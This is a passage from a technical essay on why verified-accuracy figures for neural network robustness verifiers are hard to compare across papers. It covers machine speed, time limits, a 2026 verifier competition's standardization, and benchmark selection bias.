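Shortening the limit does not correct for machine speed either. Suppose the new machine is $s$ times as fast as the old one for this verifier. A limit of $L$ seconds on the new machine then corresponds to $sL$ seconds on the old one, and the copied verified accuracy should be

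$$V_{\text{new}}(L) = V_{\text{old}}(sL).$$

Cutting the old times at $L$ assumes that $s = 1$. The results that Deng and colleagues copied include three proofs, against four for FocusBranch. Two of the three copied proofs took 1,540 and 1,698 seconds. If their own machine had been 7% slower than the old one, the 1,698-second proof would have missed the limit, and at 17% slower the 1,540-second proof would have missed it too. A faster machine might have turned some of the copied timeouts into proofs, so FocusBranch's lead of one image is weak evidence of which verifier is better.

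When a paper publishes the verification time for each image, readers can check how much a difference in speed would affect its results. They can count the proofs completed within time limits of $L/2$, $L$ and $2L$, provided the original limit was at least $2L$. If the ranking is the same at all three, a twofold difference in speed would not change it. The check is approximate because the speed ratio $s$ varies between images.

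A verified accuracy copied from an earlier paper is still a valid lower bound on robust accuracy, whatever machine produced it. But if a paper subtracts it from a new figure to measure progress, the difference is biased toward the method that had more computing. Kaulen and colleagues used a 300-second limit on MNIST, where related work used 1,000 seconds, and note that a longer limit could raise their own figures. If the verifiers and machines are otherwise similar, a new method that achieves higher verified accuracy with less computing has a stronger case than one that does so with more.

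### What the verification competition standardizes

The annual competition for neural network verifiers removes several of these differences. The organizers run every tool themselves on rented cloud computers that cost about the same per hour. According to Ladner and colleagues, teams in 2026 could choose between three:

| Machine | Virtual cores | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
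| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |

Ten of the 13 tools ran on the g5 machine, three on the one without a GPU, and none on the p3. Equal cost is a reasonable definition of fairness when tools need different hardware, but it depends on cloud prices and does not guarantee equal computing power. Tools can also change machines between years, which makes their results harder to compare. The verifier PyRAT ran on the machine without a GPU in 2025 and on the g5 in 2026, so any improvement could come from new code, the new machine, or both.

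The organizers also correct for start-up time. They run each tool on trivial networks, take its shortest run time as the overhead and adjust the time limits accordingly. In 2026 the overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Without the correction, ACT would lose more than half its time on a benchmark with a 20-second limit. The correction does not cover the extra time a tool needs to load a large network, because the trivial networks are tiny.

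Time limits are set to keep each benchmark under a cap, not by judging how long verification should take. The limits for all the problems in a benchmark may total at most six hours (21,600 seconds), so the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks have 200 problems at 100 seconds each, and a text-classification benchmark with 1,080 problems allows 20 seconds each. Under this cap, a full test set of 10,000 images would get about two seconds per image. Two of the 2026 benchmarks exceed the cap, with totals of 15 and 11.5 hours.

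Unlike Kaulen and colleagues, the competition lets teams choose their tools' settings. Its results therefore show how well each tool performs when experts tune it, and a study that uses the default settings may verify fewer images. Ladner and colleagues list reduced tuning as one idea for future competitions.

### Why solved counts are not robust accuracies

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition with 3,164 solved problems, and Vibecheck followed with 3,108. The main track had 3,373 problems, so the two tools solved about 94% and 92%. These percentages are not verified accuracies.

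α,β-CROWN's total mixes 1,982 proofs with 1,182 counterexamples. Many of the problems also have nothing to do with image classification. They include aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and database systems, and the text-classification benchmark alone supplies almost a third of the total.

The official score gives every benchmark equal weight, so a verifier can solve more problems in total and still rank lower. Bright solved 2,048 problems and finished seventh, while NNV solved 1,991 and finished fifth.

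The image benchmarks come closer to a robustness study, but their designers removed most of the easy images. For CIFAR-100, they excluded images that a basic incomplete verifier could prove robust, then drew 100 of the rest at random for each of two networks. About 18% of the problems have known counterexamples, which the designers kept to catch false proofs. For the vision transformers, they excluded both the images that were easy to prove and those that a strong attack could break. These exclusions make the benchmarks better at distinguishing between verifiers, but the share of images a verifier proves robust is then useless as an estimate for the whole test set.

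The same kind of filtering can produce a high success rate outside the competition. Deng and colleagues report that FocusBranch verified 91.2% of the candidates for one MNIST network when an attacker may change five pixels. The candidates are the 57 out of 100 images with no known counterexample. FocusBranch proved 52 of them robust, so verified accuracy is 52%.

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark goes further and selects by run time. Ladner and colleagues describe how its designer sorted the images from the 1,000-second α,β-CROWN run on six networks into four groups and drew ten per network:

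| Result of the first run | Images drawn per network |
|---|---|
| Decided within 10 seconds | 2 |
| Decided in 10 to 100 seconds | 2 |
| Decided in 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 |
| Timeout | 3 |

Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark, but only 6.58% of the test set for the standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 and 1.32% for the wide network at 8/255. A verifier that decided everything except the original timeouts would score 70% on the benchmark but decide between 86% and 99% of the images in the full test sets.

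A study could correct for the selection by weighting each group by its share of the test set, but it would need far more than ten images. If a new verifier settled one of the three timeouts for the standard network at 2/255, the exact 95% interval for its success rate on timeouts would run from about 1% to 91%, or from 0.1% to 6.0% of the whole test set. The groups also reflect how hard the images were for α,β-CROWN, and different images may be hard for other verifiers.

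The competition results help researchers choose a verifier. SuperSimple, a tool that only runs PGD and then an incomplete verifier, solved 1,551 problems on the machine without a GPU, with 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Better software and hardware increased the number of proofs much more than the number of counterexamples, and verified accuracy depends on proofs.

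### Making figures comparable

The most reliable solution is to run every network with the same verifier, version, settings and machine. This measures the missing $V(\text{old}, \text{new})$ directly. It requires the original network files, since a retrained copy is a different network, and it takes a lot of computing. Kaulen and colleagues spent about 3,900 hours verifying their CNN7 networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, or more than five months on one GPU. A study that compares only a few networks needs far less computing, and it could rerun just the strongest earlier network.

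Results would depend less on the machine if a study stopped each run after a fixed number of branches instead of a fixed number of seconds. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* plots the number of branches visited alongside run time. If the verifier chooses each split using only the current branch, a proof needs the same branches in whatever order the machine processes them, apart from rounding differences. If a counterexample exists, the search stops as soon as it finds one, so a larger batch may visit more or fewer branches first.

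The drawback of counting branches is that the time per branch varies. In Bunel and colleagues' comparison with Reluplex, the new method took six times as long per branch but was still faster overall because it needed far fewer branches. Counting branches would make a verifier with slow, tight bounds look better than it is in practice. It may also leave out work outside the main search, such as the 0.2% to 6% of run time that the lookahead method spends working out the extra rules. Branch counts work well for comparing networks under one verifier but poorly for comparing verifiers.

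Publishing the verdict and time for every image takes little effort, and it lets others merge results, recalculate them under a shorter time limit and test how sensitive a ranking is to machine speed. The competition already publishes a results file for each tool and the scripts that calculate the scores. A useful file for a robustness study would also give the verifier's exact version, the settings, the batch size and the hardware. Even with these details, the file cannot show what another machine would have done with the undecided images.

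When several verifiers share a server, they compete for memory and cores, and a run can time out because of the others. BenchExec, an open-source tool from software verification research, addresses this on Linux by assigning each run its own cores and memory and enforcing the limits. It also measures the time used by the program and any processes it starts. BenchExec makes timings on one machine more repeatable, but it doesn't correct for speed differences between machines, and its processor-time figures leave out work done on a GPU.

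The competition's organizers have also released their evaluation platform, so anyone can run the same procedure on their own server. Ladner and colleagues intend it mainly for testing tools before submission. A robustness study could use it to standardize installation, start-up and time limits, but would still need to run all its networks on the same kind of machine.
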